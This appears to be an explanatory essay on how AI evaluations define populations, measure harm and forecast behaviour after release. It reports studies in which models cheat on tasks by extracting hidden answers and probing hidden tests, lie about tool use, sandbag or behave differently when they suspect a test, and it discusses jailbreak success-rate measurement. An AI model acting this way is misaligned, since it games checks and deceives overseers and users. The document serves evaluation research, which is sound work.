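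They also added facts about the users to the questions. For highly vulnerable users with financial questions, adding five facts reduced the gap between the two ratings from 1.74 points to 0.89 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 1.88 to 0.71 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A hospital or company that samples its logs will often lack such facts. The log contains the girl's question about losing weight but doesn't mention her illness, so an evaluator who reads only the log would probably mark the answer as safe.

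### Which runs count

An evaluator must also decide how to treat runs that don't clearly count as successes or failures. Leaving out refusals can make a model look far more successful than its users find it, and how the evaluator treats runs in which the model cheats can matter even more.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon (the length of tasks it completes half the time). METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained.

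| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is more than twenty times the lowest. METR normally counts cheating as failure. That suits a customer who wants working software, because a program that passes the tests by reading the answers is useless to her. Excluding the cheating runs is closer to Harding and Sharadin's test for abilities, which discards outputs that are not attempts at the task. But it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which helps explain the very wide interval. Counting cheating as success treats the test result as final, so a model can get credit for extracting hidden source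 code, which is an ability but not the one METR set out to measure.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks its harness prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate might differ in a customer's product.

### Attackers choose their requests

The average over ordinary traffic is a poor measure of misuse risk. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attempt to get help with a crime, and half of these attempts succeed. Then only 0.0005% of all answers give such help, but the success rate per attempt is 50%, and attackers can retry. The mix of attacks also depends on the model's weaknesses, because once someone publishes a prompt that works, others will copy it.

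Evaluators usually report an attack success rate. Despite its name, this is usually the share of goals (the harmful requests an attacker wants answered) that attacks achieve, not the share of attacks that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and other researchers at Microsoft argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that people often compare these rates when they measure different things. What a rate estimates depends on the distribution of goals, the conditions of the attack, the criterion for success and how the evaluator combines several attempts at the same goal.

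Their main example is a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two ways to attack Llama 2, an older Meta model. The new method succeeded on 89% of goals and the established one on 31%. But the new method generated 392 answers for each goal, under 49 different settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful one. The established method, which adds a string of odd characters to the prompt and refines it over 500 steps, got only one answer per goal. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 independent answers is harmful is

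1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%.

The result therefore does not show that the new method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 prompts from another study, in which a smaller Llama 2 model had complied with 31% of them when asked once, with no attack. They sampled 50 answers to each prompt at a high temperature, and the model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 attack methods in the original study scored 88%, though the two studies used different judges.

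The goals can also be poorly chosen. The same 160 prompts included ten that were supposed to violate company rules on political activities, and the original study reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Some of the reported successes may therefore have been compliance with harmless requests, which is not evidence of danger.

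Errors by the judge can make equally safe systems look different. If a judge recognises a share *t* of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, a system whose true rate is α gets an expected score of

*t*α + *f*(1 − α).

Suppose two systems both give harmful answers half the time. On the first system, a judge flags 90% of harmful answers (*t* = 0.90) and 30% of harmless ones (*f* = 0.30), so the measured rate of harmful answers is 60%. If the same judge has *t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 on the second system, the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right about 80% of the answers in both cases, so reporting its overall accuracy would not reveal this discrepancy.

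For misuse, an evaluator has to specify what the attacker wants, what he knows, which tools he has and how many attempts he can make. Clymer and colleagues, like Barnett and Thiergart, compare the testers with the real attackers, and they count the total effort users put into finding jailbreaks.

### Thresholds for novices and experts

Some companies specify a type of attacker in their safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines levels of dangerous capability that trigger extra safeguards. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the High level if it gives "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known threats beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It reaches the Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of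 making a biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment.

The same model could therefore cross one threshold but not the other. For example, a model that patiently explains standard laboratory methods might help a novice a great deal but an expert hardly at all.

For cyberattacks, the framework describes targets and the degree of human involvement rather than a type of attacker. When OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, the company's *Path to Astra* explained that the model, given the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The relevant population is the systems under attack, so a test on badly defended software would not settle whether a model has reached that level.

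A study of whether a model helps novices needs participants who are novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind, with 153 participants over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with such models blocked.

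The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial was designed for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, so it was too small to show much about an outcome this rare. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a wide interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

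The statistical significance of one secondary result depended on which participants the researchers counted. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of everyone assigned AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who met the attendance requirement, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (p = 0.025). The estimated benefit was similar in both analyses (a ratio of 1.25 in the first and 1.28 in the second), so comparing only their significance would exaggerate how much they disagree.

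The trial is evidence about novices in Boston who used mid-2025 models. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the results concern the models' capability and not the protected products the public used. The participants also had less background on average than OpenAI's definition of a novice might suggest, since only half came from biological fields. Most importantly, the result should not be applied to experts or to the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of worst-case risk.

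### Human comparison groups

Claims such as "safer than a human driver" involve a second population, of people, which has to match the deployment population. Suppose a company's robotaxis have 3 injury crashes per million miles (an invented figure). They drive only on the streets of one city and never on motorways, where human drivers crash much less often per mile.

| Human comparison group | Injury crashes per million miles |
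|---|---|
| All drivers on all roads, police reports | 2.25 |
| All drivers on the same streets, police reports | 4 |
| All drivers on the same streets, including unreported crashes | 6 |
| Taxi drivers on the same streets, including unreported crashes | 2.5 |

The robotaxis look more dangerous than human drivers when compared with the national average, partly because half of the miles in that average are on motorways, where the injury crash rate is 0.5. The human rate on the city's streets is 4. If police never hear about a third of human injury crashes, and the company records all of its own, the comparable human rate is 6, twice that of the robotaxis.

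The last row shows that the choice of drivers also matters. Drivers in general include some who are drunk, tired or inexperienced. If the robotaxis mostly replace professional taxi drivers, whose rate is 2.5, they would add injuries. Matching the roads and crash recording methods makes the comparison fair, but the right group of drivers to compare against depends on whom the system would replace.

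Random assignment solves the matching problem in the biology trial, because both groups came from the same pool and worked in the same laboratory over the same weeks. But the control group used the internet of 2025, while the threshold in OpenAI's framework specifies a comparison with the tools of 2021. If the newer internet is more helpful, a model's benefit over the 2021 tools would be larger than in the trial.

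Updating a human baseline can also make a threshold harder to reach. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement if its effect is comparable to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. If a company kept updating the baseline, its models might never reach the threshold, since its researchers would already have last year's AI tools.

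### Four criteria for the boundary

There are at least four ways to decide which uses belong in the population, and they give very different results in the dosing example. Suppose Model A's manual says it is for short questions in English.

| Criterion | What it covers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Short English questions | 2% | 3% |
| Foreseeable use | All three strata, in unknown proportions | 2% to 15% | 3% |
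| Actual traffic | All three strata, in the original mix | 4.5% | 3% |
| Worst-affected group | Questions in other languages | 15% | 3% |

Intended purpose has the advantage that a developer can state it before release. It is central to the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which defines it as the use a system's provider has in mind, including the context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Kempermann and colleagues note that the Act assigns duties on this basis for uses it considers high-risk. But a developer can make a system look safer by describing a narrower use in its manual. Here, Model A looks like the safer choice by this criterion, even though the hospital knows that some of its nurses write in Portuguese.

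The Act limits this problem by requiring providers of high-risk systems to also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. This includes innocent mistakes, such as a nurse typing a question in a language that the manual excludes. Foreseeability is useful for deciding what to test, but it doesn't establish how common each use is, so it gives only a range for Model A's average.

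Actual traffic gives the proportions of each kind of use and is the best basis for predicting how many errors the hospital will see. But relying on it makes current use the standard. If Portuguese-speaking nurses stop using Model A because its answers are bad, the average quality of answers improves even though no nurse gets a better answer.

The rate for the worst-affected group can serve as a minimum standard, but it is a poor basis for predicting totals. It also becomes unreliable when the groups are small, because the highest rate observed among many small groups is often due to chance. Suppose an evaluator divides 1,000 of Model B's answers into 50 groups of 20, and the true error rate is 3% in every group. There is about a 65% chance that at least one group will have three or more errors, an observed rate of at least 15%.

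These criteria can be used together. A hospital can choose which requests to test based on foreseeable use, weight the results by actual traffic, and use the worst-affected group to set a limit that applies whatever the average result. Intended purpose then serves mainly to state what the developer takes responsibility for.

### Three hard cases

Releasing a model can change how people use it. Suppose Model B answers so well in Portuguese that nurses who used to write in English switch, and requests in languages other than English rise from 10% to 30% of the total, while short English questions fall to 40%. The hospital could not have seen this in last year's logs, which came from a worse system, but it can still compare the two models under each mix. Model A's rate is 4.5% in the old mix and 7.1% in the new one, while Model B's is 3% in both, so the choice doesn't depend on which mix the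 hospital expects. When the choice does depend on the mix, the hospital could begin with a limited release and check actual use before going further.

A group can also be too small to measure. Long conversations in other languages are 0.4% of requests, and estimating an error rate of about 20% to within 5 points takes roughly 250 of them. A hospital with 10,000 requests a month would need more than six months to collect that many. Asking Portuguese-speaking staff to write test conversations would be quicker, though their questions may differ from real ones. Merging the group with all other long conversations would give a precise rate of about 6%, but that is probably far below the smaller group's own rate. Until the hospital has enough cases, it would do better to report that the rate is unknown and have a pharmacist check those answers.

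The hardest case is a developer who draws the boundary to make its results look good. Model A's developer could truthfully publish 2% for its intended purpose, 3.3% for all English requests or 2.25% for the filtered app, and call any of these "harmful errors in hospital use". Each boundary has a respectable justification. For example, developers should state a product's intended purpose in its technical manual, and the filter does protect people who use the app. An outsider therefore can't tell from the boundary alone whether the developer chose it before or after seeing the results.

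### Fixing the boundary in advance

Committing to a boundary before testing removes that doubt. Hong and colleagues registered their trial and its main outcome before the participants started work. They registered the detailed analysis plan later, but before they knew who had used AI. So they could not quietly substitute the favorable cell culture result for the disappointing main one.

Because METR's standard rule on cheating already existed, readers likewise know that METR did not choose 11.3 hours after seeing the alternative results. A rule fixed in advance also shows which figure the evaluator would have published if the model had behaved normally, but it does not make the measurement reliable, and METR says this one is not.

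The main objection is that nobody can foresee every problem. Hong and colleagues had to lower the pass mark for the virus production task after the study ended, because the original mark did not allow for limits in the experiment. They made the change before learning who had used AI, and they disclosed it. Evaluators can also reasonably accept a change if the person making it could not have known whom it would favour, or if readers can see the results with and without it.

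Companies also revise their thresholds as the technology changes. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its critical capability levels, and it added another set of levels in April 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising its own framework. A company should not be held to an outdated definition, but if it moves a boundary without saying so, readers cannot compare its earlier and later claims. When the clinics open abroad, the hospital can publish Model A's 8.4% error rate for the new mix of requests beside the 4.5% that the old mix would have given, so that readers can tell a change in the requests from a change in the model.

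## How well samples of real use predict behaviour after release

A developer can't sample a new model's deployment population before release, because nobody has used the model yet. It can instead give the new model requests that people sent to the previous one and assume that future requests will be similar. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, comparing forecasts for several models with what the company measured after release.

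### Replaying old conversations through a new model

The method, which they call deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any new kinds to the list.
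4. Fix the marking instructions and count how often each kind occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

The hospital group could do the same by having Model B answer last year's requests to Model A. Replay stops after one reply, but Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in early experiments.

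The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model that reasons before it replies, did the marking.

The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The sample covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, conversations with file attachments, and the API, which other companies use to build products on the models. A hospital app would probably use the API, so the study's rates do not describe requests like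 the nurses'.

### When OpenAI fixed its forecasts

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were "outcome-blinded", meaning that the researchers fixed them before looking at the results. For the earlier models, they applied the method in retrospect. They registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the replay software after the release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the results.

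Because the forecasters were blinded to the measured rates, they could not adjust the forecasts to fit them. But blinding doesn't show that OpenAI could have made equally good forecasts in time to decide on the release, because the software that produced the forecasts did not yet exist in that form. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered" without mentioning the later update.

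The researchers compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one did. The other uses difficult prompts, which are real requests on which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI already uses these prompts when it decides whether to release a model. Models misbehave on them far more often than in ordinary use, so the researchers used a line fitted to three earlier models to convert the rates into ordinary ones. Difficult prompts were available for nine of the 20 behaviours.

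After seeing the results, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for these simpler methods. One was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Both corrections made deployment simulation look worse by comparison. For each stage, the table shows the *p*-value, which is the probability of an advantage at least as large as the one observed if deployment simulation were no better.

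| GPT-5.4 forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| 20 April, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The last figure is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The 6 March forecasts did not significantly beat either alternative.

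### Right about direction, less reliable about rates

The most quoted result is that deployment simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common from one model to the next in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for difficult prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method was right "92 percent of the time", but the figure covers only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and difficult prompts got seven. These are the cases where both methods were available and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. With smaller changes included, the simulation got 20 of 27 cases right and difficult prompts got 16.

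Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were about extremist content. No model produced extremist content on those prompts, so the method predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecasts, though the simulation got all four right.

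Predicting the rates themselves was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
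| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. Its worst failure is in the last row, on calculator hacking, where a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had done a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, while a forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

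Deployment simulation predicted rates after release more accurately than difficult prompts did for six of nine behaviours. For non-violent crime, the forecast was 12.0 from simulation and 0.7 from difficult prompts, and the real rate was 11.4. Simulation was also more accurate than the previous model's rates for 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better.

That average depends heavily on common behaviours. If the forecast rate is p and the observed rate is q, the score is

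−[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)],

and a lower score is better. For a given q, the score is lowest when p equals q. Compared with a perfect forecast, the 2.5-fold miss on fabricated facts added about forty times as much to the score as a 3.5-fold miss on extremist content, which is much rarer. A company more worried about extremism than about fabricated facts would want different weights.

Two other statistics make the method look better than this comparison does. OpenAI reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, and Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. Both figures pool three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a median error of about a factor of 1.5 both for the simulation and for reusing the previous model's rates, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87. Some behaviours are a hundred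 times as common as others, so any method that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation.

Williams and colleagues point out that among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted eight more accurately than the previous rates did. But choosing behaviours because they changed puts a forecast of no change at a disadvantage, and nobody knows before release which ones will change. The simulation was also wrong by more than a factor of two on five behaviours, and each time its forecast was too low, which is the worrying direction.

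### Changed traffic and imperfect replay

A forecast can fail because people send the new model different requests, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying both GPT-5.2's conversations and GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. If replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations gives different rates from those seen in real use, the difference must come from the replay, apart from chance. Any difference between the two replays must come from the change in requests.

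Forecast errors caused by a change in traffic and by an inaccurate replay can partly cancel. Suppose the hospital forecasts Model A's error rate after the clinics open abroad by replaying requests from before. The replay lacks the drug database that the real app consults, which makes errors 1.5 times as common and raises the forecast from 4.5% to 6.75%. The real rate turns out to be 8.4%, about 1.24 times the forecast. The change in traffic raised the real rate by a factor of 1.87, but the forecast was closer than that because the missing database had inflated it. If the hospital fixed only the database, its forecast would fall to 4.5% and become less accurate.

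For GPT-5.4, the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference. The finding is encouraging because a developer can improve its own software but can't control what people ask. However, the researchers have not yet reported new ChatGPT forecasts made with the fix.

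Rates also varied a good deal while the same model was in use. For a typical behaviour, this variation was larger than the change from that model to the next, though the largest changes came between models. OpenAI updated the models' hidden instructions and made other adjustments during these periods, so changes in what people asked may explain only part of the variation.

Differences between two models may partly reflect differences between the periods sampled. For example, the GPT-5.2 sample includes Christmas and New Year, while the GPT-5.1 sample ends on 9 December. Williams and colleagues used long periods to cover more kinds of use, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

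### Rare failures and new tools

Replay can reveal a failure only if it occurs in the sample. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and still recommends adversarial testing for rare and severe harms.

The automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour has been tested little. The researchers found that it would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. But they checked this in retrospect, and OpenAI says calculator hacking was the model's most frequent misaligned behaviour, so it was probably easy to find. The search found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, and the researchers conclude that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. A behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in the sample, and they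 assume that the search would detect anything that appears at least ten times.

Tasks that involve tools are harder to replay. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, change them or send network requests. Letting an unreleased model repeat such a task on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees and asked a third model to tell real runs from simulated ones. At first, the third model mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

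The simulated runs looked realistic to one model. The researchers also published forecasts for GPT-5.5's use inside OpenAI, but did not compare them with its behaviour afterwards. If a new model has a tool that its predecessor lacked, old conversations will contain few requests that call for it.

### When the model can tell it is being tested

If a model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave differently from how it would in use. The test then affects the behaviour it is meant to measure.

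Williams and colleagues had one copy of GPT-5.2 read finished conversations and judge whether each was a test or real use. They used other copies to search GPT-5.2's private reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for any mention of oversight.

| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
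| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20% to 26.80% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The traditional tests included maths competition problems, coding tasks and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. The copy of the model acting as judge usually relied on obvious clues to identify tests, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. It judged 5.1% of the replayed conversations to be tests, almost the same percentage as for real conversations.

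Models may still recognise a test after the obvious clues are removed. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) describes experiments by Needham and colleagues in which models distinguished tests from real use better than chance, even without explicit markers.

Suppose a model misbehaves on 4% of the requests it classifies as real and never on those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 98.9% of test items correctly, its measured rate is 1.1% × 4% = 0.044%. In real use, where it classifies 5.38% of conversations as tests, the rate is 94.62% × 4%, or about 3.8%, which is 86 times the test result. Matching the test's languages and conversation lengths to real use would not correct this, because the misbehaviour depends on whether the model classifies the request as a test. In a replay where it classified 5.1% of conversations as tests, the measured rate would also be about 3.8%.

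These numbers are based on the assumption that a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, but recognising a test may not change its behaviour. A model may know that a maths problem comes from a competition and still solve it as it would for a student. There is some evidence that suspecting a test does affect behaviour, though. The copies that read GPT-5.2's reasoning judged that thoughts about testing influenced its decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. The effect can also make a model look less capable. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models underperformed in evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging.

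In the comparison with real ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations, but a forecast for a new model uses conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies. The new model might notice that it did not write those replies, and this experiment could not test for that.

### A developer marking its own forecasts

OpenAI built the models, holds the logs, designed the method and judged the results. The researchers disclosed failures and mistakes that had favoured their method, which is a good reason to take the figures seriously. But they used the same grader before and after release, so comparing the two rates won't reveal errors the grader makes equally in both. If the true rate of fabricated facts is 400 per 100,000 in both the replay and real use, and the grader detects only half of them, the forecast and the result will both be 200 and the forecast will look perfect.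 OpenAI had already validated the graders for its earlier safety reports, but detecting some kinds of deception depends on the model's reasoning revealing its intentions, and the reasoning of future models may not reveal them.

As of early October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the study, and nobody could repeat all of it without OpenAI's logs. Outsiders can instead replay public conversations, such as those in WildChat, a collection of about a million from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their forecasts of misbehaviour rates differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of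 two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the dosing example, if the true rate were 4.5%, a forecast off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 1.8% or 11%. A forecast off by a factor of 1.75 would be about 2.6% or 7.9%. Model A's rate is only 1.5 times Model B's, so neither kind of replay could reliably distinguish them if the forecast errors for the two models were independent. If the replay distorted both rates by the same factor, the comparison would still be correct.

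*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examined where WildChat conversations predict real behaviour. The conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, even though they were more than a year older than the model. But about two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. For the six behaviours most closely related to tools and long tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few extreme misses may explain much of that difference, because the average error across all misalignment categories, including these six, was only a factor of 3.6.

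Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. In the main paper, which covered fewer models, the error rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A bigger difficulty for outsiders is that they can't check their own forecasts. OpenAI knows that its forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 because it could compare them with private data. An auditor who replays WildChat through another company's model can't make that comparison, and the error could be larger because WildChat contains conversations with older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies this way. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations,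 the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. This agreement supports the ranking, but neither method measured how often the other companies' models misbehave in real use.

### People acting on medical answers

Evidence from outside OpenAI also shows that test scores can be a poor guide to how models behave in use. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap and give two recent examples. In one study, training language models to sound warmer made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In another, models that had done well on benchmarks gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers over more than 300,000 real medical interactions. The second example is hard to interpret without a rate, because even one error in 10,000 interactions would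 mean about 30 bad answers.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised trial, led from Oxford, that shows in more detail how good answers can fail to help. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to look for help however they normally would at home. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, such as a sudden, severe headache. They then had to name conditions that might explain it and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Each group completed 600 cases.

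| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People assigned a model were no better at choosing an action than people who weren't, and were worse at naming a relevant condition. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the group without an assigned model.

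Information was lost at two points in the conversations. First, the models' replies included a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when the models were given the full description, partly because users left things out. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms. Second, even when a model's replies included a relevant condition, users often left it out of their final answer. The replies included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and users were not much better at picking out the right ones.

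Deployment simulation could detect the first problem, because it replays the incomplete messages people really send. But it stops at the model's reply, so it can't show whether anyone understood or followed the advice. A hospital would need a trial with its nurses to find that out.

Neither of two tests without real users predicted the trial's results. The first used medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the corresponding case right. In the second, another language model played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users, and they did well on different cases from real users. Their choices of action also varied much less than real people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, all ten runs chose the right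 action or all ten chose a wrong one.

The trial also differed from real use. The participants were not ill, and each received £2.25 to act out a written case. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models were much weaker than those of late 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using those models will also do better.

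## Selective reporting and what a report should state

An evaluator who has fixed the model, the questions and the marking scheme can still choose which result to publish. She may try ten prompts and report only the highest score, which can mislead readers even if every number in the report is correct.

### The best of ten settings

Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% in each of ten settings, and a test of 625 questions measures each rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or 3.1 points, above the true rate. An evaluator who reports only the highest score will therefore report about 53% on average.

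| Settings tried | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

The excess is smaller if the settings use the same questions, because an easy set of questions raises all ten scores. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the excess falls from 3.1 points to 2.2.

Selection also distorts comparisons. If a developer tries its own model in ten settings, reports the best result, and tries an equally good rival in only one, its model will come out ahead ten times in eleven. Selection can also lower reported harm rates. Suppose the supplier of Model A tries ten wordings of its hidden instructions on 1,000 hospital requests each, and the true harm rate is 4.5% with every wording. The lowest of the ten results will be about 3.5% on average, which makes Model A look almost as safe as Model B.

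Usually some settings really are better than others. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the standard error, the winner will on average score 4.4 points above the typical setting. Half of that lead is real, so the search was worthwhile, but the winner's score is still 2.2 points too high because of luck.

The remedy is to choose the setting on one set of questions and measure it on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Holding out a quarter of 625 questions leaves 156 for the final score, which gives a standard error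 of 4 points. That score is free of selection bias but twice as uncertain as one based on all 625 questions, a serious loss of precision for a small benchmark. Rerunning the winning prompt on the old questions would keep the full sample size, but it wouldn't help if the prompt merely happened to suit those questions.

### Mayo's severity requirement

In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, a write-up of a conference talk, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo gives a general account of what goes wrong in such cases. She argues that a claim lacks warrant if little has been done to find its flaws. Data support a claim only if it has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false.

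Suppose the evidence that a model's true success rate is above 50% is a score of 53% with a standard error of 2 points. If the true rate were exactly 50%, a single setting chosen in advance would score 53% or more only 7% of the time, so the test had a good chance of showing that the claim was false. But the best of ten independent settings would reach 53% about half the time, so the same score would be very weak evidence if it were selected that way.

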